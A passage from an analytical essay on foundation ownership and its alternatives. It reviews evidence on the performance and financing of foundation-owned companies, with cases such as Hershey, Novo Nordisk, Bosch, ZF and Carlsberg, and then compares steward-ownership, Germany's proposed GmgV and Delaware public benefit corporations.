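In *Foundation ownership and financial performance*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2004, Thomsen and Rose studied the share prices of 171 companies that stayed on the Copenhagen exchange from 1996 to 1999. Foundations controlled 20 of them. Abnormal returns, which allow for how strongly each share moves with the market, were slightly lower at the foundation-owned companies, but the difference could easily have been chance. With the random variation assumed in the earlier examples, a four-year test can detect only a gap of about 5 percentage points a year or more.

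Their result for Tobin's q is stranger. Foundation control was associated with a q about 1.5 higher, in a sample whose average was 1.4, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Taken literally, this would mean that foundation control roughly doubles a company's value. But two companies in the sample had q values of nearly 15 and more than 16. If both were among the 20 foundation-owned companies, they alone would have raised that group's average by about 1.4. Thomsen and Rose report that leaving out extreme cases did not change their basic conclusion, which was only that foundation-owned companies do no worse than others. That conclusion seems fair, and it is consistent with Kim, Matos and Xu's finding that unequal votes carry no discount in the Nordic countries.

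Looking only at large listed companies may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform as a group. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) covers almost all of Denmark's foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including small unlisted ones. On average, these companies earned less on their assets than others, although the large ones earned more than other large companies. The small ones earned less than other small companies.

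Their sales also grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% at other companies. At those rates, a company that started with the same sales as a foundation-owned one would have about a quarter more after twelve years. Thomsen attributes the slower growth to foundations avoiding acquisitions that would dilute their control or require heavy borrowing.

Slow growth can raise a company's average return even when faster growth would be worth more to shareholders. Suppose investors require an 8% return, and a company invests 100 in a project that earns 15% but turns down another project of the same size that would earn 10%. Its average return is 15% instead of 12.5%, but its shareholders miss out on 2 a year above their required return. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that this could explain part of foundation-owned companies' good results.

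Kuhn and Thomsen (2015), summarized in Thomsen's review, followed companies that changed to foundation ownership and compared them with similar companies that didn't. Performance did not change significantly relative to the comparison group. This method avoids some of the problems of comparing different kinds of company, though the founders still chose when to make the change.

### Longer time horizons

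Founders often set up a foundation so that the company will be run for the long term. To test whether this happens, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. Equity financed 52% of the assets at foundation-owned companies and 42% at the rest. Managers were also less likely to leave, after allowing for the larger number of managers at foundation-owned companies.

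A loss increased managers' chance of leaving more at foundation-owned companies than at family companies, so the foundations weren't simply lenient. The difference may arise because relatives find it harder to dismiss one another.

Thomsen and colleagues also scored companies on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46, a small gap that came mostly from differences in financing. Among large companies, foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index. The data on research spending were poor, but the results still offer only weak support for the idea that foundations free companies to make big long-term bets.

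The difference in survival is much larger. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of foundation-owned companies last beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Many founders set up a foundation only after about 30 years in business, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But even after age 30, foundation-owned companies disappeared much more slowly than others.

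Thomsen and colleagues' measure of survival can mislead investors because it treats a company that another firm bought much like one that went bankrupt. A foundation that turns down every offer will do very well on this measure, even if shareholders would have gained from a sale.

### Evidence from other countries

The German results are slightly less favourable. Herrmann and Franke (2002) found that foundation-owned companies were somewhat more profitable than others, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for other characteristics. Draheim and Franke later matched foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry and found a significantly lower return on equity. Part of the reason is that the foundation-owned companies borrowed less, which lowers return on equity even if the business is just as good. Draheim and Franke (2017) also report that these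 companies used more labour than similar firms but paid about the same wages.

According to Thomsen's review, Achleitner and colleagues (2017) studied 52 announcements by listed German companies that a foundation was buying or selling their shares. Share prices rose on the 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake, which suggests that investors see some value in such reductions. Prices did not fall significantly on the 30 announcements of an increase, perhaps because an increase often changes little. A foundation that goes from 60% of the votes to 65% was already in control, while one that reduces its stake may make a takeover possible.

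The broadest comparison is more encouraging for foundations. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned. They matched each foundation-owned company with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had a higher Tobin's q and return on assets. Their share prices also reacted better when they announced acquisitions, the reverse of what Masulis, Wang and Xie found at dual-class companies with a wide wedge. Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that foundation ownership caused these better results, since founders choose it for reasons that are hard to measure.

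There is some evidence that the purpose also affects behaviour. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance ratings. However, those ratings measure general good conduct, which may be quite different from a founder's purpose.

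### What separates strong foundations from weak ones

Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. Each foundation held more than half of its company's votes. They built an index of how much each foundation behaves like a separate owner and tested whether companies do better when it does.

Each company gets a score from zero to five. It gets one point if no more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's board, one if the foundation has a different address, and one if the foundation owns more than one company. It also gets a point if the charter has a general charitable purpose, and another if the company has outside shareholders, whether or not its shares are listed. The table shows the average return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax divided by total assets.

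| Score | Return on assets | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

The differences are very large, but only about five companies got the top score. After adjusting for size, age and industry, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher.

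Companies earned 9.4% when some of the foundation's board, up to a quarter, came from the company, compared with 3.5% when none of it did and 4.0% when all of it did. One or two shared members presumably keep the foundation's board informed without leaving it to judge its own work. Companies with higher scores also replaced their chief executives more often, especially after poor results.

Hansmann and Thomsen argue that a certain distance leads the directors to see themselves as "virtual owners", standing in for the founder. Profits may instead affect the index, since profitable companies can more easily list their shares, buy other businesses and pay for separate offices. To check this, they calculated the index for 1998 and found that it predicted profits several years later, while profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score. This makes it less likely that profits explain the link,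 though they had profits for only one early year.

The link between index scores and profitability was much weaker within each company over time. A company whose score rose did not become noticeably more profitable. Scores hardly changed during those years, so this was a weak test, but some lasting quality of the better companies could still explain both their scores and their profits.

Denmark's savings banks provide a contrast. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations and required most of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some had taken excessive risks, partly because the foundations failed to monitor them, and in 2011 parliament dropped the requirement for overlapping boards. These banks also had no successful founder whose example the directors might want to live up to. Investors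 valuing a foundation-owned company should probably look closely at who sits on the foundation's board.

### The sale that Hershey's trust abandoned

Foundation ownership is rare in the United States because of a 1969 tax law. A private foundation that holds more than 20% of a company's voting shares must pay a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still doesn't sell the excess. One exception is the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School for needy children and holds most of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey.

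In July 2002 the trustees announced plans to sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would harm the local community and persuaded a court to block one temporarily. The trustees then abandoned the plan, and the price dropped to $65.00.

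Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these events to estimate what the trust's control cost. Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet* reports that they found abnormal returns of more than 25% when the sale was announced and nearly −12% after it was cancelled. They calculated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and cost the trust about $850 million. If both figures are right, the other shareholders bore more than two-thirds of the loss, although they had no say in the decision.

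Shares in almost any company jump when a buyer appears, and the takeover premiums in the studies that Oxera reviewed averaged 20 to 40%, so the jump does not prove that the trust's control had been lowering the share price by a fifth. The fair comparison is with an ordinary company that nobody has yet offered to buy. If the chance of an offer is one in three, as in the golden-share example, and the premium is 25%, a controller who would refuse every offer lowers that company's share price by about 8%, which is still a substantial penalty but much smaller than 20%.

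Hansmann and Thomsen object that Klick and Sitkoff studied one company over a short period. Hershey's shares did better than both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the sale and over several decades. This is good evidence that the trust didn't ruin the company, but it doesn't answer the main point, because a well-run company can still be worth more to a buyer, and shareholders lose that extra value if the controller won't sell.

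In this case the trustees were willing to sell, and a politician stopped them. Investors in a company controlled by a charity therefore have to consider the officials who supervise the charity as well as its trustees. Denmark's regulator can't intervene in ordinary business decisions, but its power to approve extraordinary steps could matter most when someone offers to buy the whole company.

### How far to trust the good results

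The comparison group may be too weak. Foreign companies often buy successful Danish companies, which then leave the Copenhagen exchange and drop out of the studies. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their successful companies stay in. Suppose ten ordinary companies earn 10% on average, and the best two, which earn 20%, are sold to foreign buyers. The remaining eight earn 7.5% on average, so foundation-owned companies that earn 9% look better than them, even though they earn less than the original ten.

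Founders may also create foundations mostly for companies that are already doing well. Hansmann and Thomsen think this can't explain the results, because foundations had owned the companies in their sample for roughly four decades on average, long enough for an early advantage to fade. But Thomsen found in 1999 that the relative performance of foundation-owned companies declined as the companies aged, which suggests that some of the early advantage came from the founder.

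Tax is a weaker objection. Until 1987, a Danish founder who gave shares to a foundation avoided inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes. This helps explain why Denmark has so many foundations, but the companies themselves pay the same taxes as their competitors, so their profits can be compared.

The results may not hold outside Denmark, a small country where business leaders know one another and corruption is low. The German and Swedish studies, and Schröder and Thomsen's international study, suggest that foundation ownership can work elsewhere, though mostly in countries with similar institutions. The failed savings banks show that Danish business norms alone aren't enough to make it work.

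The results also depend heavily on a few large companies. Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and Carlsberg were the three most valuable companies in Denmark at the time of Hansmann and Thomsen's study, and foundations controlled about 70% of the Danish stock market by value. A size-weighted average mostly reflects how those companies did, while an unweighted average gives more influence to the many small companies, which did worse than their peers. The samples all end by 2020, so they miss Novo Nordisk's enormous rise in value on the success of its weight-loss drugs and the fall that followed.

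Much of the research comes from Copenhagen Business School, and industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, have helped pay for it. The researchers have also published unfavourable results, such as the poor profits of small companies, but more independent research would be valuable.

Together, the studies give little reason to think that investors pay much less for shares in large, listed, foundation-owned companies. They provide less evidence about young companies that need to grow quickly, which differ most from the companies studied.

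### Novo Nordisk's new board

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation made rare public use of its power over Novo Nordisk. The company's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as competitors gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In May, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave and that the foundation wanted more influence on the board. In October, seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, said they would step down because they could not agree with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. Shareholders elected new directors in November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became chair of the board.

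The share price fell only slightly on the October news. This is hard to interpret, because investors had known since May that the foundation wanted changes, and its 77% of the votes left little doubt that it would get them. Investors may also have disliked losing the independent directors but welcomed a faster response to the company's problems, in which case the two reactions would have partly cancelled out.

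The overhaul is evidence against the idea that foundations are passive owners. The foundation held 28% of the capital, so it lost $28 billion for every $100 billion that the company's value fell. This gave it a strong financial reason to act, which a trust with no shares would lack.

The drawback is that the two boards are now less separate. Hansmann and Thomsen found the best results where one or two people sat on both, so a shared member is not a reason for concern. But when the same person chairs both boards, the foundation has to judge decisions that its own chair helped to make.

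## How foundation-owned companies raise money

A foundation can replace a company's directors, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025, but it usually has little money to give the company. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) note in *Enterprise Foundations* that foundations often keep their wealth in a single business. An ordinary company that needs cash for an acquisition can sell new shares, but in a foundation-owned company, each new voting share that someone else buys weakens the foundation's control.

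Many foundations can let their stake in the company shrink only so far. A charter may require the foundation to keep a majority of the company (Thomsen, 2012, *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?*). The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has to keep a controlling interest in Novo Nordisk (Buchanan and Kaya, 2024, *Foundation Ownership and Creditor Governance*).

Suppose a foundation owns 60% of a company worth €1 billion, each share has one vote, and the foundation must keep at least half of the shares. The company can sell outsiders €200 million of new shares, which reduces the foundation's stake to half (€600 million out of €1.2 billion). After that, the foundation has to buy half of every issue. If its only income is dividends from the company, these issues raise no net money, because the company must first pay out as much as it raises. For example, a €50 million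 dividend gives the foundation €25 million, enough to buy half of a €50 million issue.

### Four ways around the limit

The simplest way to pay for growth is to keep profits in the company. If a company earns 11% a year on its shareholders' equity, about what Danish foundation-owned companies have earned, and pays out 30% of its profit, its equity grows by

0.11 × 0.70 = 7.7% a year

If debt grows in proportion, the whole business can expand at that rate. This is plenty for a brewer in a mature market. But profits shrink in bad years, when a company may urgently need to invest.

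Borrowing is faster. Lenders don't get votes, so the foundation keeps control as long as the company can pay its debts. But the company owes interest whether or not it makes a profit, and it has to repay or refinance the loan when it comes due.

The company can also sell shares with few votes or none, as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have done. If each of the foundation's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the foundation keeps a majority of the votes until its stake falls to about 9% of the capital. Its charter may also require it to hold a minimum share of the capital, which could limit further share sales well before that point.

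A fourth option is to sell part of a subsidiary. Buchanan and Kaya give the example of Mahle, a German maker of car parts. Its foundation owns 99.91% of the unlisted parent company, while shares of a Brazilian subsidiary, Mahle Metal Leve, trade on the stock market. If a parent sells 40% of a subsidiary worth €500 million, it raises €200 million without reducing the foundation's votes in the parent. But it gives up 40% of that subsidiary's future profits, and it has a limited number of subsidiaries to sell.

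### What lenders ask for

Foundation-owned companies tend to get good terms from lenders. Buchanan and Kaya studied 411 listed companies between 2003 and 2021. They matched each of the 137 companies whose largest shareholder was a foundation with two others of similar size in the same industry, one controlled by a family and one whose largest shareholder was an institutional investor, such as a fund or an insurer. The loan data cover 2003 to 2016.

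The table shows averages for each group. The credit ratings are from the agency S&P, on a scale where BBB is 14 and BB+, the highest "junk" rating, is 12. A secured loan gives the lender a claim on particular assets. Covenants are promises in a loan contract, such as a cap on further borrowing. If the company breaks one, the lender can step in.

| | Foundation | Family | Institutional investor |
|---|---|---|---|
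| S&P rating | 14.2 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Estimated chance of default | 1.08% | 1.63% | 1.76% |
| At least one secured loan in a year | 9% | 23% | 17% |
| Covenants on a year's new loans | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Average length of loans | 56 months | 52 months | 48 months |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.25% |

The gap in ratings matters because it falls around the line between investment grade and junk, and many funds are not allowed to buy junk bonds. But much of it comes from other differences between the companies, such as the lower debt and steadier share prices of foundation-owned companies. Foundation-owned companies rated 1.6 notches higher than the other two groups combined, but only 0.6 notches higher after Buchanan and Kaya adjusted for size, debt, profits and share-price volatility. Even that could be chance, since S&P rated only 26 of the foundation-owned companies.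 The gap in the chance of default also shrank, from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points, but remained clearly significant.

The differences in loan terms mostly remained after the same adjustments. Foundation-owned companies were 12 percentage points less likely to have a secured loan, and their loans were about seven months longer.

The evidence on interest is much weaker. After adjustment, foundation-owned companies paid about 0.07 percentage points less in interest, or €280,000 a year on a loan of €400 million. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only 88 companies had the necessary data. When Buchanan and Kaya also allowed for how developed each country's financial markets were, the gap became barely significant. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog lists lower interest rates among the benefits of foundation ownership, which is more than these figures support.

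A larger problem is that the groups come from different parts of the world. About 42% of the foundation-owned companies were Nordic and 3% were North American, compared with 8% and 28% of the others. Buchanan and Kaya had too few foundation-owned companies to make comparisons within each country, so the gap in covenants could partly reflect differences between Nordic and American banking habits. The gap shrank from 1.7 to 1.1 once they allowed for financial development.

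They also used a low threshold, counting a company as foundation-owned if its largest shareholder was a foundation with at least 10% of the votes. They took the ownership data from 2020 annual reports, so companies that had failed by then are missing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund Kaya's work. Even with these doubts, lenders seem to treat foundation-owned companies at least as well as others.

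### Why lenders may like an owner whom shareholders distrust

Lenders and shareholders want different things from a company because a lender gets back a fixed sum at best, while shareholders keep whatever is left. Suppose a company owes lenders 100 next year and has to choose between two plans. The safe plan will leave it with 120 before repaying them. The risky plan has an even chance of leaving it with 190 or 30.

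| Plan | Average value | Lenders get, on average | Shareholders get, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Risky | 110 | 65 | 45 |

Shareholders do better with the risky plan, even though it makes the company worth less. Lenders know this and protect themselves with higher interest, covenants and collateral. A foundation that mainly wants the company to survive would choose the safe plan. Shareholders may find such an owner too cautious, since some risky plans are worth more than the safe one, but lenders gain little when a risky plan succeeds.

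Foundation ownership can also protect lenders from takeovers. A buyer may load the company with debt to pay for the purchase, which makes the existing loans riskier. A foundation that refuses to sell prevents this, but the other shareholders miss out on a takeover premium. Thomsen adds that many foundations help their companies in financial distress, though he notes that other owners often do too.

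Buchanan and Kaya couldn't observe why banks offered better terms, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Lenders also have a reason to be wary. An ordinary company that has borrowed too much can sell new shares to repay its loans, but a foundation-owned company may be unable or unwilling to do that. This matters little while its debts are low, as they usually are.

### Bosch pays its own way

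Bosch is the best-known unlisted case. Its foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes, while a separate industrial trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, controls the company with about 93% of the votes. Bosch could in principle sell capital to outsiders without weakening the trust's control. But it is a GmbH, a type of German company whose shares can't trade on a stock exchange, and its founder wanted it to stay financially independent, so it relies on profits and borrowing.

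Lenders have trusted Bosch so far. In September 2025, two agencies rated it A, according to MNI's *Robert Bosch*. That is nearly three notches above the average foundation-owned company in Buchanan and Kaya's sample. Fitch Ratings (2026) still rated it A in May 2026, but with a negative outlook, meaning a downgrade may follow.

In 2025 Bosch bought the heating and air-conditioning business of Johnson Controls and Hitachi for about $8 billion, the largest takeover in its history according to Industriemagazin's *Bosch*. *Developing forward*, by Bosch's then chief executive and its finance chief (Hartung and Forschner, 2026), reports a loss after tax of €0.4 billion that year, largely because of €2.7 billion in restructuring costs. Free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was €0.3 billion. At that rate the purchase would take more than 20 years to pay for,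 so the money had to come from savings and borrowing.

Bosch could afford this because it had saved for a long time. Equity still financed 41.6% of its assets at the end of 2025, and it had €7.4 billion in liquid funds. Hartung and Forschner said Bosch wanted to pay for growth "primarily from our own resources", but they also wanted easier access to lenders. Bosch had been able to sell bonds only for a limited period after it published its annual accounts. In 2026 it published half-year accounts for the first time so that it could sell bonds more flexibly. Sales in that half-year rose 3.6% to €46.4 billion, according to Gasgoo's *Bosch First-Half 2026 Sales Reach 46.4 Billion Euros, Maintains Full-Year Forecast* (2026). But operating profit in the car-parts business fell by almost a fifth to €1.3 billion, according to trend's *Bosch-Gewinn sinkt im Autogeschäft* (2026).

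Bosch isn't short of money, but a company that chooses not to sell shares needs a large reserve, and one big purchase in a weak year can use up much of it.

### ZF borrows too much

ZF Friedrichshafen, another German maker of car parts, was less able to absorb setbacks. The Zeppelin Foundation, which the city of Friedrichshafen administers, owns about 94% of it. ZF paid more than $12 billion for the American company TRW in 2015 and more than $7 billion for Wabco, a maker of truck brakes, in 2020. It borrowed heavily for both purchases, and then the car market weakened.

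ZF lost €2.1 billion in 2025, which left equity at only 13.3% of its assets, less than a third of Bosch's level. In June 2026 ZF had net debt of about €9.8 billion, or 2.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, down from €10.5 billion, or 3.21 times earnings, a year earlier. Part of the improvement came from cutting research spending by 7% and investment in plant and equipment by 19% compared with the first half of 2025.

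ZF also agreed to sell its driver-assistance business for €1.5 billion. 凤凰网's *百亿负债压顶！德国零部件巨头断臂求生* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as a good business that ZF gave up to reduce its debt. Rhein-Zeitung's *ZF schreibt wieder Gewinne* (2026) reported in July that ZF was profitable again after two years of losses, but its debts were still high in October, according to Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *ZF kommt mit Sparprogramm voran* (2026).

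An ordinary listed company in this position might sell new shares. If ZF raised €3 billion that way, its net debt would fall from 2.75 to about 1.9 times earnings, a much larger improvement than it managed in a year of cuts. The foundation owns 94% of the shares, so it could let outsiders buy new ones equal to more than 80% of the current number and still have a majority. The limit on new equity therefore comes from the foundation's reluctance, which applies long before it would lose control. The foundation would have to share future dividends, and buyers would probably pay a low price for a company that had just lost €2.1 billion.

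ZF can still borrow. Gasgoo's *ZF 2025 Financial Report* says that demand for a €1 billion bond in February 2026 was about six times the amount on offer, though that doesn't show how much interest ZF had to promise. The foundation isn't to blame for all of ZF's difficulties. Companies with ordinary shareholders also make expensive acquisitions with borrowed money, but foundation ownership changes how a company recovers from them.

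### Carlsberg rewrites its charter

Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's capital. That year the foundation lowered the minimum to 25% but kept a requirement to hold at least 51% of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg and the Dutch brewer Heineken bought Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival, and Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner by selling new low-vote shares.

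Under the old charter, the foundation would have had to put up more than 15 billion kroner to keep its stake above 51%. The new charter allowed the stake to fall, and Buchanan and Kaya report that it had fallen to 29% by the end of 2022.

The need for capital widened the gap between the foundation's votes and its ownership, so it kept its power but has less money at stake when it uses it. Its ownership can't fall much further unless its minimum stake is lowered again. With the foundation at 29%, Carlsberg could sell outsiders new shares equal to about 16% of the existing ones before the foundation reached that minimum.

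A limit on ownership lasts only as long as the people who can change it would rather keep it than raise money. Having to get the Danish regulator's approval slows a change but didn't prevent this one. A founder who cares mainly about control could require the foundation to hold a minimum share of the votes but not of the capital, so that a large acquisition doesn't force trustees to amend the charter.

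### How much the limit matters

Investors do not seem to charge foundation-owned companies much more for capital. Large listed ones show no clear discount in their share prices, and their loans cost about the same as other companies' loans or slightly less. The penalty is more likely to be a limit on how much they can raise, which is hard to measure because there is no record of the investments a company would have made with more money. Danish foundation-owned companies have slower sales growth, which is consistent with such a limit but could also come from caution.

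The limit can save a company money by preventing bad acquisitions. Carlsberg gained full control of Russia's largest brewer by buying Scottish & Newcastle, and the Russian state seized the brewer in 2023. ZF would probably be in better financial shape today if borrowing for its acquisitions had been harder.

How much the limit matters depends mostly on how fast a business has to grow. A company that needs to grow only 7.7% a year may never be constrained by it. But if a foundation owns a company outright and the company has to sell new shares equal to 40% of the existing ones every year, the foundation loses its voting majority with the third sale when every share has one vote. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and the new ones carry one, it loses its majority with the eighth. Few foundation-owned companies have needed money at that pace, but companies that develop large AI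 models do.

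## Steward-ownership and public benefit corporations

Few founders can endow a foundation the size of Carlsberg's. Some who want similar protection for a smaller company choose steward-ownership, which divides votes and profits by contract. Others, mostly in the United States, set the company up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), which requires little more than a suitable charter but protects the mission much less.

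### Two rules and how to make them stick

Purpose, a network that promotes steward-ownership, defines it by two rules: people connected to the company and its mission keep control, and profits serve the mission instead of enriching the owners. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* adds that nobody can buy voting control, and that the company reinvests most of its profits after paying its investors. An asset lock stops anyone from keeping the proceeds for themselves if the company is sold.

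These rules are hard to enforce because people who hold all the votes can normally rewrite a company's charter. If ten stewards control a company worth €50 million and could split half the sale price equally, each would gain €2.5 million by abolishing the rules and selling. According to Triodos' *Characteristics of steward-ownership*, no EU country has a legal form designed to prevent this, so companies adapt the forms they have.

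One solution is a veto share, the private version of a golden share. Typically the stewards hold 99% of the votes, and an outside foundation holds the other 1% along with a veto over any sale of the company or change to the two rules. The foundation receives nothing from a sale, so it has no financial reason to allow one. The Purpose Foundation in Basel holds veto shares in companies around the world, so, as Purpose points out, a company doesn't have to set up its own foundation.

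Another solution is to put the votes in a trust. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave the company away. A new trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the total, and has to protect the company's environmental purpose. The other 98% went to a non-profit organization that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Purpose groups Patagonia with Bosch because both keep control in one body and the economic rights in another. Neither case shows what investors would pay for the arrangement. Patagonia's family owned all the shares and sold none.

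A company can also set up steward-ownership through share classes. Thomas (2023), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, describes an American model in which managers hold all the votes, investors hold all the economic rights, and an independent foundation holds a veto. Thomas thinks mistrust is the main obstacle for mission-driven companies. Managers can't be sure that investors will respect the purpose, and investors can't be sure that managers will pursue profits, so these companies often struggle to raise money. The veto mostly addresses the managers' concern. Investors without votes still depend on the managers and need contractual protection.

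### How investors earn money without votes

Shareholders in an ordinary startup make most of their money when another company buys it or it lists on a stock exchange. A steward-owned company may never be sold or listed, so investors usually get their money back from the company itself. They might buy non-voting preferred shares, which pay dividends before any other shares do. The contract can require the company to buy back the shares out of its profits at an agreed price. It can also cap the total that investors receive, and their claim ends when they reach the cap.

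Suppose an investor puts in €1 million and the contract caps the total payment at three times that amount. If the company pays the full €3 million after ten years, the yearly return is

3^(1/10) − 1 = 11.6%

Earlier payments raise the return, and delays lower it.

| How the company pays the €3 million | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| €300,000 a year for ten years | 27.3% |
| €600,000 a year in years six to ten | 15.0% |
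| One payment after ten years | 11.6% |
| One payment after fifteen years | 7.6% |

The cost of money raised under a cap of three therefore depends heavily on the payment schedule. Paying €300,000 a year would also be a heavy burden for a young company, since one earning €500,000 a year would have only €200,000 left for growth. Contracts can link the payments to profits, which eases the burden in bad years but makes the investor wait longer.

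The cap matters even more when some companies fail. If an investor backs ten companies on the single-payment terms and three pay nothing, the average annual return falls from 11.6% to 7.7%. With five failures it is 4.1%, and with seven the investor loses money. Venture capital funds, which invest in startups, can absorb seven failures in ten because one of the others may return fifty times the investment, but a cap of three times rules that out. To earn 11.6% a year when seven in ten fail, the investor would need the three survivors to return an average of ten times the investment.

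This kind of financing therefore suits companies with fairly dependable profits. A startup with a high chance of failure needs either a much higher cap or investors who will accept lower returns because they support its mission.

### Little evidence to compare

Testing whether investors charge for steward-ownership itself would mean comparing the terms a steward-owned company gets with those the same company would get with ordinary voting rights. No study seems to have done this. The deals are private, and there is no public record of returns and defaults across them. Purpose runs its own investment vehicles for steward-owned companies and describes the money as "patient, purpose-aligned". Investors of that kind may accept worse terms than others would, so even a complete record of their deals wouldn't show what the wider market charges.

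There is also no good comparison of how long steward-owned and conventional companies survive. Most Danish foundation-owned companies, whose long lives supporters often cite, had already succeeded under a founder for decades, and a state regulator supervises their foundations. A startup that sells a veto share to a foundation in Basel has neither advantage. Most companies that call themselves steward-owned adopted the structure too recently for anyone to know how long they will last.

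### Germany's company with locked assets

Germany plans to create a legal form that would make the asset lock permanent without a foundation or a veto share. The governing parties promised it in their coalition agreement as the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), roughly "company with locked assets". *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, a plan published by the justice and finance ministries in early 2026, describes how it would work.

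A GmgV would have to keep all its profits. Members would generally have one vote each, whatever they had invested, though a founder could have extra votes or a veto. Members couldn't sell their membership or leave it to their heirs, and those who left would get back at most what they had invested. They couldn't remove the asset lock by changing the charter, and the company couldn't convert to another German legal form. If it closed, any assets left after paying its creditors would go to another GmgV or to the state.

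The ministries also want to ban payments that depend on profits, including bonuses for managers, profit-linked loans and silent partnerships, in which an investor receives a share of profits but has no say. The company could pay no more than the usual interest rate on its loans. These rules would close a loophole that lets stewards legally drain the company's money by selling generous profit rights to friends. But they would also rule out a deal like the €1 million example if the payments depended on profits. Banks rarely lend to young companies without collateral, so these companies would have few other ways to raise money.

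In July 2026 the Greens, an opposition party, asked parliament to call for a bill as soon as possible and without this ban. Their motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), argues that investors can safely share in profits as long as they have no votes, because the separation of votes from economic rights is what protects the assets. It also opposes a periodic tax that the ministries want in place of inheritance tax. The motion cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of 417 medium-sized family companies said they could imagine using such a form.

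The German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) has objected to the lock itself. Its notice *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) lists harder financing, poor allocation of capital and the dangers of a permanent guarantee. In early November the legal form was still only a plan, according to *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release from a critic of the lock, and the government had apparently not published a draft bill.

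### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is a much looser arrangement, and thousands of companies use it. Delaware introduced its version in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one public benefit, and directors must balance it against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, the director has no personal interest in it, and a sensible person could have approved it.

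Only shareholders who own enough stock can sue to enforce the balance. Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* sets the minimum at 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $1 billion, 2% is $20 million. At a listed company worth $10 billion, $2 million is 0.02%, so many investment funds would qualify. Customers, employees and neighbours can't sue, although the benefit may be meant for them. The company must report to shareholders on its mission every two years but doesn't have to publish the report.

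Shareholders can also vote to end a company's PBC status, which in Delaware takes a simple majority. Delaware once required 90% of the shares to approve a conversion to a PBC, but lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The Value of a Public Benefit Corporation*, conclude that shareholders control a PBC much as they control an ordinary company. They also examined the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to have legal force. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, argues that the law's default rules undermine the PBC as a commitment to a mission, though a company can write stricter rules into its charter.

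Any discount for public benefit corporation status should be limited because the commitment is weak. If shareholders thought the status was costing them 10% of the company's value, half of them could vote to remove it and recover the loss. The status is hard to remove only when a founder or trust holds the votes, and then investors are mostly pricing that control rather than the legal form.

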